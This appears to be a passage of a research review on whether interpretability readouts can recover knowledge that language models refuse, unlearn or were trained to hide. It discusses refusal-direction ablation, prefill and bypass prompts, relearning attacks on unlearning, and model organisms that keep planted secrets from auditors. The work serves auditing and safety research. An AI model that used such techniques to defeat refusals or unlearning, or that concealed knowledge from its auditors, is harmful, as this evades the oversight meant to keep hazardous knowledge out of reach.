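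These probes detect a property of the request rather than an answer the model withholds, and they relied partly on the request's wording. When both harmful and safe requests contained alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the words. This lead shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model on an independent set, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A similar comparison with a text-only classifier would be useful for Shrivastava and Holtzman's occupations, because words such as "engineer" recur in many job titles and could help predict income or the share of women.

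To check whether the models use the information, Shrivastava and Holtzman had them compare pairs of entities, for example by asking which of two countries had higher income inequality. They sampled up to 15,000 pairs for each attribute and converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

probability of choosing A over B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a score of 3 and B has a score of 1, the model should choose A 75% of the time. The researchers then compared the ranking by these scores with the ranking by the probe's predictions. In the larger Gemma model, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 both for the IQ of occupations and for their share of women.

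The agreement suggests that the models use the same information to compare entities as they do to state a number. It doesn't prove this, because the researchers didn't test whether changing that information in the activations also changed the models' choices. They also had to bypass refusals to get the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the information affects ordinary conversations, such as the ones about career advice that the researchers worry about.

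### What a correlation leaves out

The probes were trained to predict the models' own answers, many of which can't be checked against a true value. Nobody has measured the percentage of people in each occupation who regularly lie at work, and the attractiveness of a country isn't measurable. A successful probe shows that the model associates "lawyer" with a certain number, which could be a stereotype from its training data.

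The models also didn't refuse every question. Before the bypass, they refused 63% on average, but the rate varied widely. The larger Gemma model refused every question about dishonesty in an occupation and none about yearly income. The researchers highlight the agreement with pairwise comparisons for two attributes, the share of women and IQ. The same model refused only 10% of the questions about the share of women but 80% of those about IQ, so the evidence about refusal is stronger for IQ.

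The probe may also have predicted the answers from something correlated with them, such as national wealth. Suppose a model's answers about national IQ have a correlation of 0.8 with wealth, and the activations encode wealth but nothing about IQ. A probe could then reach a correlation of 0.8 with the answers by reading wealth alone. Testing the probe only on countries with similar wealth would be one way to check this. If its predictions became useless, it had probably been reading wealth. The pairwise comparisons don't rule this out, because a model could also use wealth to decide which country to name.

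The probes had little success with the fictional people, about whom the models had no facts to learn. This suggests that the probes weren't merely fitting noise, because a method that could produce high correlations from any activations and answers should have done so for the fictional people too.

The models may also form their answers partly in response to the question. When the researchers trained probes on activations from the two bypass prompts instead of the neutral sentence, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases for one prompt, but rose in some cases and fell in others for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the models may be making up some answers on the spot, but they consider the overall improvement small and conclude that the bypass prompts and the neutral sentence mostly draw on the same information.

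The need for labelled examples is an even bigger problem for someone who wants refused content. To train a probe on the chat model's answers, they would have to bypass its refusals hundreds of times, and anyone who can do that could get the missing answer the same way. The base-model probes avoid this problem, but a person with the base model can usually ask it directly. A probe is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether refusal training changed a model's associations or only stopped it from stating them.

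Decoding a rating is also far easier than decoding a procedure. A rating from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, and a probe that is off by five points is still informative. A procedure with ten steps and 20 options at each step has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible versions. One wrong step can make the procedure useless, and a decoder that got each step right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

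The activations may not contain the whole procedure, because a model works out its answer one token at a time. After a neutral sentence about a chemical or a machine, the activations might encode that the chemical or machine is dangerous but not how to make it. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied only numerical attributes, and they say they did not test their method on harmful tasks. Getting the model to write out a procedure would be more practical than reading it from the activations.

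### Why refusing and knowing can come apart

A model's activations can contain an answer that the model refuses to give, because the answer and the refusal depend on partly separate information. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream greatly reduced refusals in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and one refused to list the benefits of yoga.

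The edit had little effect on the models' other abilities. A single direction contributes only one number at each layer and token position, so most of the detail in the answers that followed its removal must have come from the rest of the model. But the study's main scores measured whether the model refused and whether its answers were harmful, not whether they were correct, so the answers could still have been wrong.

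Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the models it tested, and any direction inside such a cone can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of prompts, including requests for help with crime, requests with missing details and harmless requests that merely sound bad. Each group had its own direction, and the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4–0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

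Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for more details. They differed more clearly when removed. A model without the direction for safety refusals still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

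A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work that found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request internally as harmful. None of these findings implies that refusal training erases knowledge. Politically censored models offer a more natural test, because outsiders can check the facts the models withhold.

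### Early tests of deleted facts

Unlearning should leave nothing to recover. Patil, Hase and Bansal tested this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) using model editing, which changes a few of a model's weights to alter a specific fact. They deleted facts one at a time from models such as GPT-J, then applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers and collected the words most likely to be the deleted answers.

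The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was among a small number of candidates. This is a sensible standard for private information, because if a method reliably places someone's phone number in a list of ten, a stranger can try all ten. With 20 candidates, the logit lens recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question, which requires no access to activations, worked 29% of the time.

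Extending the edit to remove the answer from the intermediate layers as well as the output reduced the logit lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. The defence worked less well against methods it wasn't designed for, including rephrased questions. So although the logit lens can reveal incomplete deletion, failing to recover a fact with it doesn't show that the fact is gone.

More recent unlearning methods retrain the model on a larger collection of material, called the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the answers in the forget set less likely than they were in the original model. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on text from the forget set towards a random direction. Both methods also train on other material to preserve the model's general abilities.

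*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compared activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only near the output. This suggests that the model still processed the material much as before until the late layers. Similar activations are only indirect evidence that the knowledge remains, though, because a fact can account for a very small part of an activation.

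### Does unlearning erase or hide?

A more direct test is to train a reader to write out the forgotten answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* did this with a separate decoder for each layer, each starting as a copy of the model's output layer. The researchers trained the decoders on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. These decoders can produce several words, one token at a time, unlike a linear probe that returns a rating.

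The tests covered fictional authors, news articles and questions about hazardous biology. In all three cases, the decoders recovered more than the models' own outputs revealed. One news question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three different methods gave the wrong year, while decoders reading a layer near the output gave the correct one, 2005. RMU had done well against linear probes in earlier work, but on the biology questions it leaked more to the decoders than some of the methods it had outscored on a multiple-choice test.

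The decoders saw most of the forget set during their own training, so they may have learned some of this there. They could pick up recurring names, common answers or the style of the material without reading much from the activations. The comparison models had all seen the material too. Training the same decoder on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the decoder could guess by itself.

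The study also proposed a remedy, PARS, which trains the model so that the decoders fail. It helped, but much of the knowledge remained. On the news questions, the model's own score fell from 63.7 to 40.1, then rose to 45.3 after brief retraining on a small part of the forget set. The same retraining raised it to between 49.5 and 57.1 with the other methods. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question about the fictional authors, the leakage score was 73.7 with PARS, down from 84.3 before any unlearning.

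Other probes detect whether a text was in the forget set, which is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than recovering its content. Such a probe could recognise a question about a fictional author even if it couldn't recover where the author was born. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes of this kind and found that they still worked after all the major unlearning methods they tested. This could help auditors, especially since the amount of information shared by the original and unlearned models correlated with a model's vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data.

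An auditor who checks only for low accuracy can also mistake a reversed signal for an erased one. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that training against a probe can flip its reading, so that a newly fitted probe gets almost every label wrong. With two equally common labels, chance accuracy is 50%. If a probe is right only 5% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 95% of the time, so the information is still there.

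Avoiding these problems requires a test on models already known to contain or lack the facts. In November 2026, Kaleem, in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, using 12 possible cities. He then tried to make the models forget 48 of the people. For comparison, he trained versions that never saw those 48 people and made others that certainly still contained the facts. In the versions that kept the facts, he froze the lower layers and ran unlearning only on the upper ones, so the lower layers' activations were unchanged.

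The frozen-layer models' outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of models that had never learned the facts, but linear probes and the logit lens distinguished the two groups of models well. So did a relearning test, in which Kaleem retrained each model on facts about half of the forgotten people and measured its improvement on the other half. One invented person's birth city gives no useful clue to another's, so an unusual improvement on the untrained half suggests that something about those facts was still in the weights.

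Kaleem applied these tests to NPO and RMU and got conflicting results. The table gives AUC for Qwen3-0.6B, the larger of his two models, compared with a model that never learned the facts. A value of 0.5 means that the test finds no difference. The relearning range for the frozen-layer models also includes GPT-2 Small, the smaller model.

| Test | Facts known to remain | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
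| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Improvement after relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The linear probe indicated that RMU had removed the facts completely and NPO almost completely. But the RMU model relearned them even faster than the model that had not undergone unlearning. The difference for NPO was smaller, and NPO did more damage to the model's general language ability in meeting Kaleem's standard for forgetting. Knowledge can therefore disappear from a linear readout while the weights retain something that helps restore it.

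Unlearning also left a trace in the outputs because it suppressed the right answers too strongly. A model that was never taught about a person should not give their true birth city an especially low probability. The RMU model gave the true city a log-probability about 8 units below that of the never-taught model, making it roughly 3,000 times less likely. For NPO, the gap was between 23 and 46 units. Some of this came from general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores for people no model had learned about, though by less.

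This check uses only output probabilities, but it requires a matching model that was never trained on the material. Kaleem could train one because his models had at most 600 million parameters and each fact was a single token. Doing the same for a large commercial model would mean repeating most of its training. The results still show that a probe's failure to find a fact doesn't prove the fact was removed, even if the same probe works well on facts known to be present.

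### Never learning the material

Filtering the training data aims to keep a model from learning the knowledge in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and the strongest filter removed all of them, about 8–9% of the training documents. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some of them during the last part of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

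The standard four-option test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and their general abilities showed no noticeable loss.

The researchers also tried to bring out hidden knowledge by changing the models' activations. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not when the models judged each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the changes improved test-taking shortcuts rather than knowledge, which fits with the knowledge being absent from the models.

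Filtering also made the knowledge harder to add later. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods. By contrast, circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's activations on harmful text, soon lost its effect when models were retrained, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

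A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, then gave their own models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well. Filtering removes what a model could recall by itself, but not the general reading ability it needs to use a document or a search result.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the claim about retraining. It showed that two models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds, partly because their weights are scaled differently. In a toy model that computes a × b × x, the weights a = 1 and b = 1 give the same output as a = 10 and b = 0.1. But for a small training step, the change in the product a × b is proportional to a² + b², which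 is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second model therefore initially learns about 50 times faster.

Rosati and colleagues also tested rescaling on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which they retrained on questions about hazardous biology. After 293 updates without rescaling, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly and the filtered model 58.5%. Rescaling the filtered model raised its score to 69.3% without any extra data. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. They conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against retraining once scaling is taken into account.

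That conclusion rests on short runs with three random seeds, and it concerns how fast a model can learn rather than what it knew beforehand. On questions outside the retraining data, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered model 60.0%, although results varied by several points between runs. The researchers also constructed an example in which a model with no information about the target answers learns them from the retraining data in one step. Fast learning therefore doesn't show that the answers were hidden in the model.

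In relearning tests of unlearning, a model may quickly relearn the facts in its retraining data simply because it learns fast. Kaleem's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it measured improvement on people who were not in the retraining data. A model couldn't learn where these unrelated people were born from that data, however fast it learned.

Filtering also has practical limits. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling huge amounts of text accurately as the critical challenge, and proposes confining unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, which developers can then delete. This is meant to work even when the labels miss some documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which removing a whole document because of a few unwanted passages also discards useful text.

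*DETER* (2026) combines document filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject. In a model with 113 million parameters, suppression alone made the subject harder to learn later, but adding filtering gave a better balance between this resistance and general performance. The experiments used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in and models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method would work for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

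Most leading developers already filter their training data to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements of several developers in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. If a readout from one of those models finds nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the knowledge is absent or the readout missed it.

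## Can readouts expose a secret that a model was trained to keep?

Readouts can expose some planted secrets, but a simpler method often works better. In the main study, from October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues had a small model guess the secret that a larger one was trained to keep. Readouts improved its guesses in most settings. But prefill, which means writing the start of the larger model's answer and letting it continue, exposed the secret more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model they built. Prefill doesn't require access to activations. Newer readouts have done better on the third kind, but their test conditions differ too much to compare most of the scores directly.

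### Three kinds of secret

The Taboo model is named after a board game in which players describe a word without saying it. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints about one word and rejected wrong guesses, and another 150 examples in which it refused to reveal the word. They built three versions, with the secret words "gold", "moon" and "cloud". The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from hints, such as the link between gold and wedding rings or Olympic victory.

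The User Gender model also started as Gemma 2 9B. Its 500 main training examples are first-person questions, with answers that suit a woman in one version and a man in the other. For example, when a user asks how much iron someone like them needs each day, the training answer is 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male version. Other examples taught the model to say that it can't determine the user's gender.

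The Secret Side Constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives its secret in the prompt. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. The instruction might be to answer in Polish, as a limerick or in the style of a telegram. The researchers trained the model on about 43,000 examples of following both parts of the prompt and 5,000 of refusing to reveal the encoded part. They used Base64 to imitate a trigger that looks harmless to an auditor but changes the model's behaviour. It provides no real secrecy, because anyone can decode it with a free tool.

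A model that had only learned to refuse would have no secret for a readout to find, so the researchers gave each model a task that it could do well only by using its secret. The Taboo models had to pick any word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hints pointed to the secret word. The Side Constraint model had to follow 20 encoded instructions that were not in its training data. The User Gender models answered 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The original models scored at or near chance on these tasks, while the fine-tuned models did about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

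### How the auditing test works

The auditor is a smaller language model than the one it investigates, because people who audit the most capable models may also have to rely on weaker ones. It gets a transcript of one question and one reply, then guesses the secret. In some runs it also gets a readout, so the change in its score shows how much the readout helped. Llama 3.1 8B, the auditor for the Side Constraint model, can't decode Base64, so it can't read the instruction directly.

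The auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the Taboo word and one at the user's gender, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time. It gets five guesses at the encoded instruction, and GPT-4 grades how close the best guess is in meaning to the actual instruction. A 50% score on Side Constraint is therefore an average similarity, not the share of instructions recovered.

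The researchers also used their knowledge of each secret to decide where to read. For Taboo, they took activations from the tokens that open the assistant's turn; for Side Constraint, from the encoded instruction; and for User Gender, from words such as "I" and "my". In the User Gender test, the auditor first discarded SAE features with no clear link to gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) later used the same filter in *Retrieval is Enough* and found that the SAE readout fell to chance without it. Only an auditor who already suspected that the secret was about gender could have applied this filter.

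### Results on ordinary questions

The first set of questions resembled normal use, such as asking the Taboo model for a hint or the User Gender model how to improve posture at a desk. The replies can reveal the secret. The table shows the auditor's scores in percent.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
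| With tokens closest to the activation | 85.1 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| With SAE feature descriptions | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| With SAE feature tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

Ten of the 12 combinations of readout and model beat the transcript alone, but no readout was best for all three secrets. Lists of tokens worked well for Taboo, where the secret is a single word. Written descriptions of SAE features worked far better for User Gender, probably because a broad description can be enough to choose between two options. Looking up the tokens closest to the activation worked much better on the female version than on the male one, where words related to women often ranked above words related to men.

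As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the original models, which had no secret. If these had helped the auditor equally, the useful information would have come from the text rather than from the fine-tuning. On Taboo, the original model's readouts lowered the auditor's score from 42% to between 9% and 30%, because irrelevant words misled it. On User Gender, the score with these readouts was at chance or below. On Side Constraint, one of the four readouts raised the score slightly, from 24% to 27%, because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64. Most of the gains therefore came from what fine-tuning had added.

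An auditor might not need a readout for questions like these, because it could ask for more hints. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, the May 2025 study that introduced Taboo models, tested this on 20 of them. A separate 12-billion-parameter model that saw only the hints guessed the secret word of 95% of the models at least once in ten tries. The logit lens found the word for 75%, even with five candidate words per try. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer conversation might reveal their models' secrets without any special method.

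### Direct questions and prefill

The researchers used a second set of questions to press the models for their secrets, for example by claiming that the game was over. The models usually refused, which gave the auditor no information about the secret. The researchers also tried black-box methods on these questions, including prefill. In a variant of prefill, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training to keep a secret may apply mainly to the assistant's role.

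| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With tokens closest to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| With SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| With SAE feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| With a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| With a user message written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

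All four readouts beat the transcript alone on all three models, though the gains on Taboo were tiny. Prefill and its variant were far ahead on Side Constraint and moderately ahead on User Gender. The Side Constraint result is less surprising than the User Gender one because the secret is already in the prompt and the model only has to decode it.

The result on User Gender depended heavily on the opening words that the researchers supplied. They tried ten openings on a separate set of questions, where success rates ranged from 45% to 88% and averaged about 59%, not far above chance. They used the best opening in the main test, but finding it required examples with known answers. An auditor without such examples could easily choose a poor opening and do worse than the SAE descriptions, although those also benefited from tuning. On Side Constraint, the choice hardly mattered because every opening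 scored at least 98%.

Prefill failed on Taboo for a different reason. The model rarely refused once its reply had begun, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers think training suppressed the English token for the secret word but not the concept. In a separate experiment, the prefilled model revealed the word much more often when they asked for it in another language.

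### Why readouts missed secrets

The readouts did worse on direct questions. On Taboo, the auditor's score with the logit lens was 84% when the model gave hints but 4% when the questions were direct. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the models' ability to refuse without computing the secret, which appeared in the activations for only a fraction of the replies.

Prefill showed a similar pattern in the May 2025 study. It revealed the word in at least one of ten attempts for 15% of the models at the start of a conversation, and for 70% after three turns of the game. This may be because playing the game had already led the models to compute the word.

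But the explanation doesn't fit the other two models. The best readout for Side Constraint scored 49% on ordinary questions and 52% on direct ones, and the best for User Gender scored 85% and 87%. The difference may come from where the researchers took the activations. The Taboo readouts came from the start of the assistant's turn, where the activations may already reflect a coming refusal. The encoded instruction, however, is in the prompt whether or not the model refuses, and the model may associate a gender with "my" before it has processed the whole question.

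Readouts therefore probably did worse than prefill on these two models for other reasons. On Side Constraint, the auditor had to piece together a multi-word phrase from separate readouts at each token. Small auditors also struggled with long lists of features, so the researchers divided the work into stages. They argue that a person or a more capable model could have handled the same information in one step.

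### How training data made a secret too easy to read

Readouts looked much better on one of the models in the earlier draft of the study, before the researchers mixed unrelated chat into the training data. If every training conversation is about gold, training does nothing to stop the model from representing gold when the topic changes. A readout can then find "gold" in the activations for almost any input, including a question the model refuses.

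With the chat added, training favored representing gold only when it was relevant, and the readouts' scores on Taboo fell to the low values in the second table. Readouts are still described in the abstract as the most effective methods on the one model where prefill did poorly, but none of them scored above 5% on direct questions.

The control with the original model couldn't have revealed this problem, because it only shows that the signal comes from fine-tuning, which also caused the artefact. Running readouts on unrelated inputs would be a better check. If "gold" appears while the model is answering a question about the weather, the readout is probably detecting a side effect of narrow training rather than a secret that the model is using.

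High scores on model organisms therefore depend partly on how researchers planted the secret. Even the corrected models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues warn that a secret learned during ordinary, multi-stage training might be spread more widely through the activations and harder to read. It might also be easier to find by other means. Nobody has tested either possibility with these models, because they contain only planted secrets.

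### Activation oracles and retrieval

Activation oracles improved on these readouts later in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues tested them with the same direct questions and prompted the oracle for the secret once, with no separate auditor. On Taboo, the oracle output the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier readout. On Side Constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It beat the best black-box method on two of the three models, but not on Side Constraint, where prefill had already scored over 95%.

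The Taboo result means that the activations sometimes contained the word when the earlier readouts missed it, so not every failure can be explained by the model refusing without computing the secret. But the oracle read activations from the whole prompt, while the logit lens read only those from the opening of the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues also tested 20 Taboo models rather than three.

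In July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi reported a much higher score for an oracle on Taboo, 80%. Their test was easier because they asked the models for hints, which requires the models to use the secret, and counted related words as correct, such as "music" when the secret was "song". The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much oracles improved.

Their own method needs no training. They collected 26 million activations from about 3,900 ordinary documents and stored each one with the text around it. To interpret an activation from a Taboo model, a language model looks up the most similar stored activations, reads the accompanying texts and names their common theme. If those texts were about jewellery, bullion and mining, it might guess "gold".

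| Method | Taboo | User Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from stored activations | 73% | 94% |
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51% | 72% |

The Taboo guess took a single lookup. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that most of the oracle's advantage on this task comes from matching activations to familiar text rather than a deeper understanding of the model. The scores are consistent with this conclusion but don't show that the oracle works this way internally.

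On User Gender, the method relied less on retrieval. The language model wrote contrasting sentences and used their activations to compute a gender direction. It then checked which way fine-tuning had shifted the activations at words such as "my". Like the SAE filter, this requires the auditor to know in advance that the secret concerns gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried their methods with and without subtracting the original model's activations and reported the better result.

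### Natural language autoencoders

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, September 2026) tested NLAs on 12 new Taboo models. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs had trained only on the original versions of those models, and they produced one description for every token position in a transcript. They still named the secret word in 14% to 27% of these descriptions, depending on the model.

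These figures aren't comparable with the auditor's success rates, because an auditor who reads every position has many chances to see the word but must also pick it out from everything else in the descriptions. When the researchers read only 5% of the positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, they found at least one description related to the secret 96% as often as when they read every position, compared with 59% for the same number of random positions. They had learned which places to favour from other transcripts with known secrets.

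The researchers also checked whether the NLAs were simply reconstructing the prompt. The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three secret words. On identical text, 12% to 25% of descriptions named the model's own secret word, while at most 2.8% named another model's. The difference must have come from the fine-tuned models' activations. The word was also readable before the reply began. For the Llama model, it appeared in 21% of descriptions of the user's message and 15% of descriptions of the reply.

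Torrielli and colleagues followed the training recipe of the May 2025 study, which used only conversations from the game, so their models may represent the secret word even when the response doesn't require it. Comparing models that hide different words doesn't rule this out, because each model would carry a trace of its own word. Their result therefore may not contradict the idea that a model can refuse without computing its secret, though it seems to.

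In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues looked for such traces. They ran a Taboo model and its original version on the same neutral prompts, subtracted the original's activation from the Taboo model's to remove much of what the two have in common, and gave the difference to an NLA. They counted a success if any of four descriptions named the secret word. They tested 20 Taboo models for each of four original models and recovered most of the secrets.

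The best positions were often in the standard text that comes before the user's message. The question hasn't appeared at that point, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model processes even this fixed opening. An auditor can therefore look for the secret without thinking of a question that would bring it out. But we would expect this result from models that represent their secret all the time. A secret that a model computes only when a question requires it might leave no trace in the opening text.

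Some of the successes were false positives. The NLA often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models hiding other words, which inflated the scores for the models that were hiding those two. For most other words, it mentioned the secret far more often for the model hiding it than for the other models.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further on activation differences, rewarding them for naming the secret word. On seven words that were not used in this training or in choosing its settings, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

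Comparing activations requires access to the original model, and the NLA must still work on the fine-tuned one. Most of the Taboo models had changed little enough that it did, but Llama's NLA reconstructed activations noticeably less well after Taboo training, especially on prompts about the game. The original Qwen NLA was no longer usable on a version of Qwen that had been trained extensively on code.

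## What do readouts find in released models?

Readouts can find withheld information in models where nobody planted a secret, but mostly they show that the information exists or flag a false answer. Researchers who wanted facts from censored Chinese models had more success with unusual prompts and extra training than with readouts. On ordinary factual questions, activations often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does. Anthropic's audits rely more heavily on readouts, which they use to look for signs that a Claude model has recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

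### Facts that censored models leave out

Models from Chinese developers often refuse, deflect or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used this censorship to test auditing methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers didn't have to train either model to hide anything.

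The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, then answered each question 20 times. They split its answers into single facts, had another model check them, and kept those that appeared at least three times, which gave them over 1,500 reference facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man.

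The Qwen models' occasional correct answers are the evidence that they learned such facts. A model samples its tokens at random, so the same question can get a denial on one attempt and a detailed, true answer on the next. The question doesn't contain those details, so they must come from the weights. A correct yes or no could be a lucky guess, but a correct list of specific symbols is unlikely to be one. A fact that appears in 10% of answers has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so an auditor who asks repeatedly is much more likely to find it than one who asks once.

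The researchers pooled ten answers per question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers included it than contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from the smaller model with normal questioning, and 73% after fine-tuning it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics. The training examples contained none of the missing facts, so they must already have been stored in the model.

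Two methods that leave the weights unchanged also worked well. One had the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat, and the other filled the prompt with truthful answers to unrelated questions. They may work partly by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty, since random chat in the prompt also helped. No method removed all the false answers.

Methods that worked on planted secrets didn't always work on released models. Having the model write the user's next message exposed two of the three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues planted, but on the Qwen models it produced less honest answers than normal questioning did. Qwen3-32B usually went on to write a reply as well, and the reply was still censored.

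The researchers favored questions that sometimes drew true answers over questions that the models always refused. This made hidden knowledge easier to find, so the 73% figure doesn't estimate how much a censored model knows about censored subjects in general. The other 27% of the facts may also be in the weights, since the Qwen models had ten chances to mention each fact, while GPT-4.1-mini had 20.

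### Telling false answers from true ones

Readouts did better at recognising false answers than at recovering facts. One study trained linear probes on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the assistant made the same statement, such as "the blue whale is the world's largest mammal", but the user had asked for accurate information in one example and false information in the other. A probe could therefore tell the two apart only by how the instruction had changed the activations.

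Probes trained on pairs unrelated to Chinese politics could often distinguish the models' false answers on the subject from true ones. This suggests that the censored models internally represent whether their answers are true. The test wasn't completely blind, because the researchers chose among probes partly by their results on answers to the ten tuning questions.

Asking the model to judge an answer worked about as well as using the probe, or better. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did. The probe nearly matched this accuracy on the smaller model but did worse on Qwen3-32B. The probe's main advantage is that it needs less computation, since it only calculates a weighted sum, while a model may write a long assessment before giving its verdict. The wording of the question also mattered. When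 the researchers asked the smaller model whether its own last answer contained inaccuracies, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

These comparisons leave out borderline answers, on which the measures of honesty disagreed. Censorship often works through omission and half-truths, so both methods would probably do worse on a full set of answers.

Sparse autoencoders revealed little. A few features seemed to add information, but most only reflected the words that activated them. For example, an auditor learns nothing new from a feature for protests that activates on the word "protest".

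The researchers also tried the two prompting methods on three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Honesty scores started below 30 out of 100 and rose considerably. These models were too large for the team to test methods that need access to weights or activations, so the study's evidence on readouts comes only from the two Qwen3 models.

### Right answers that a model rarely gives

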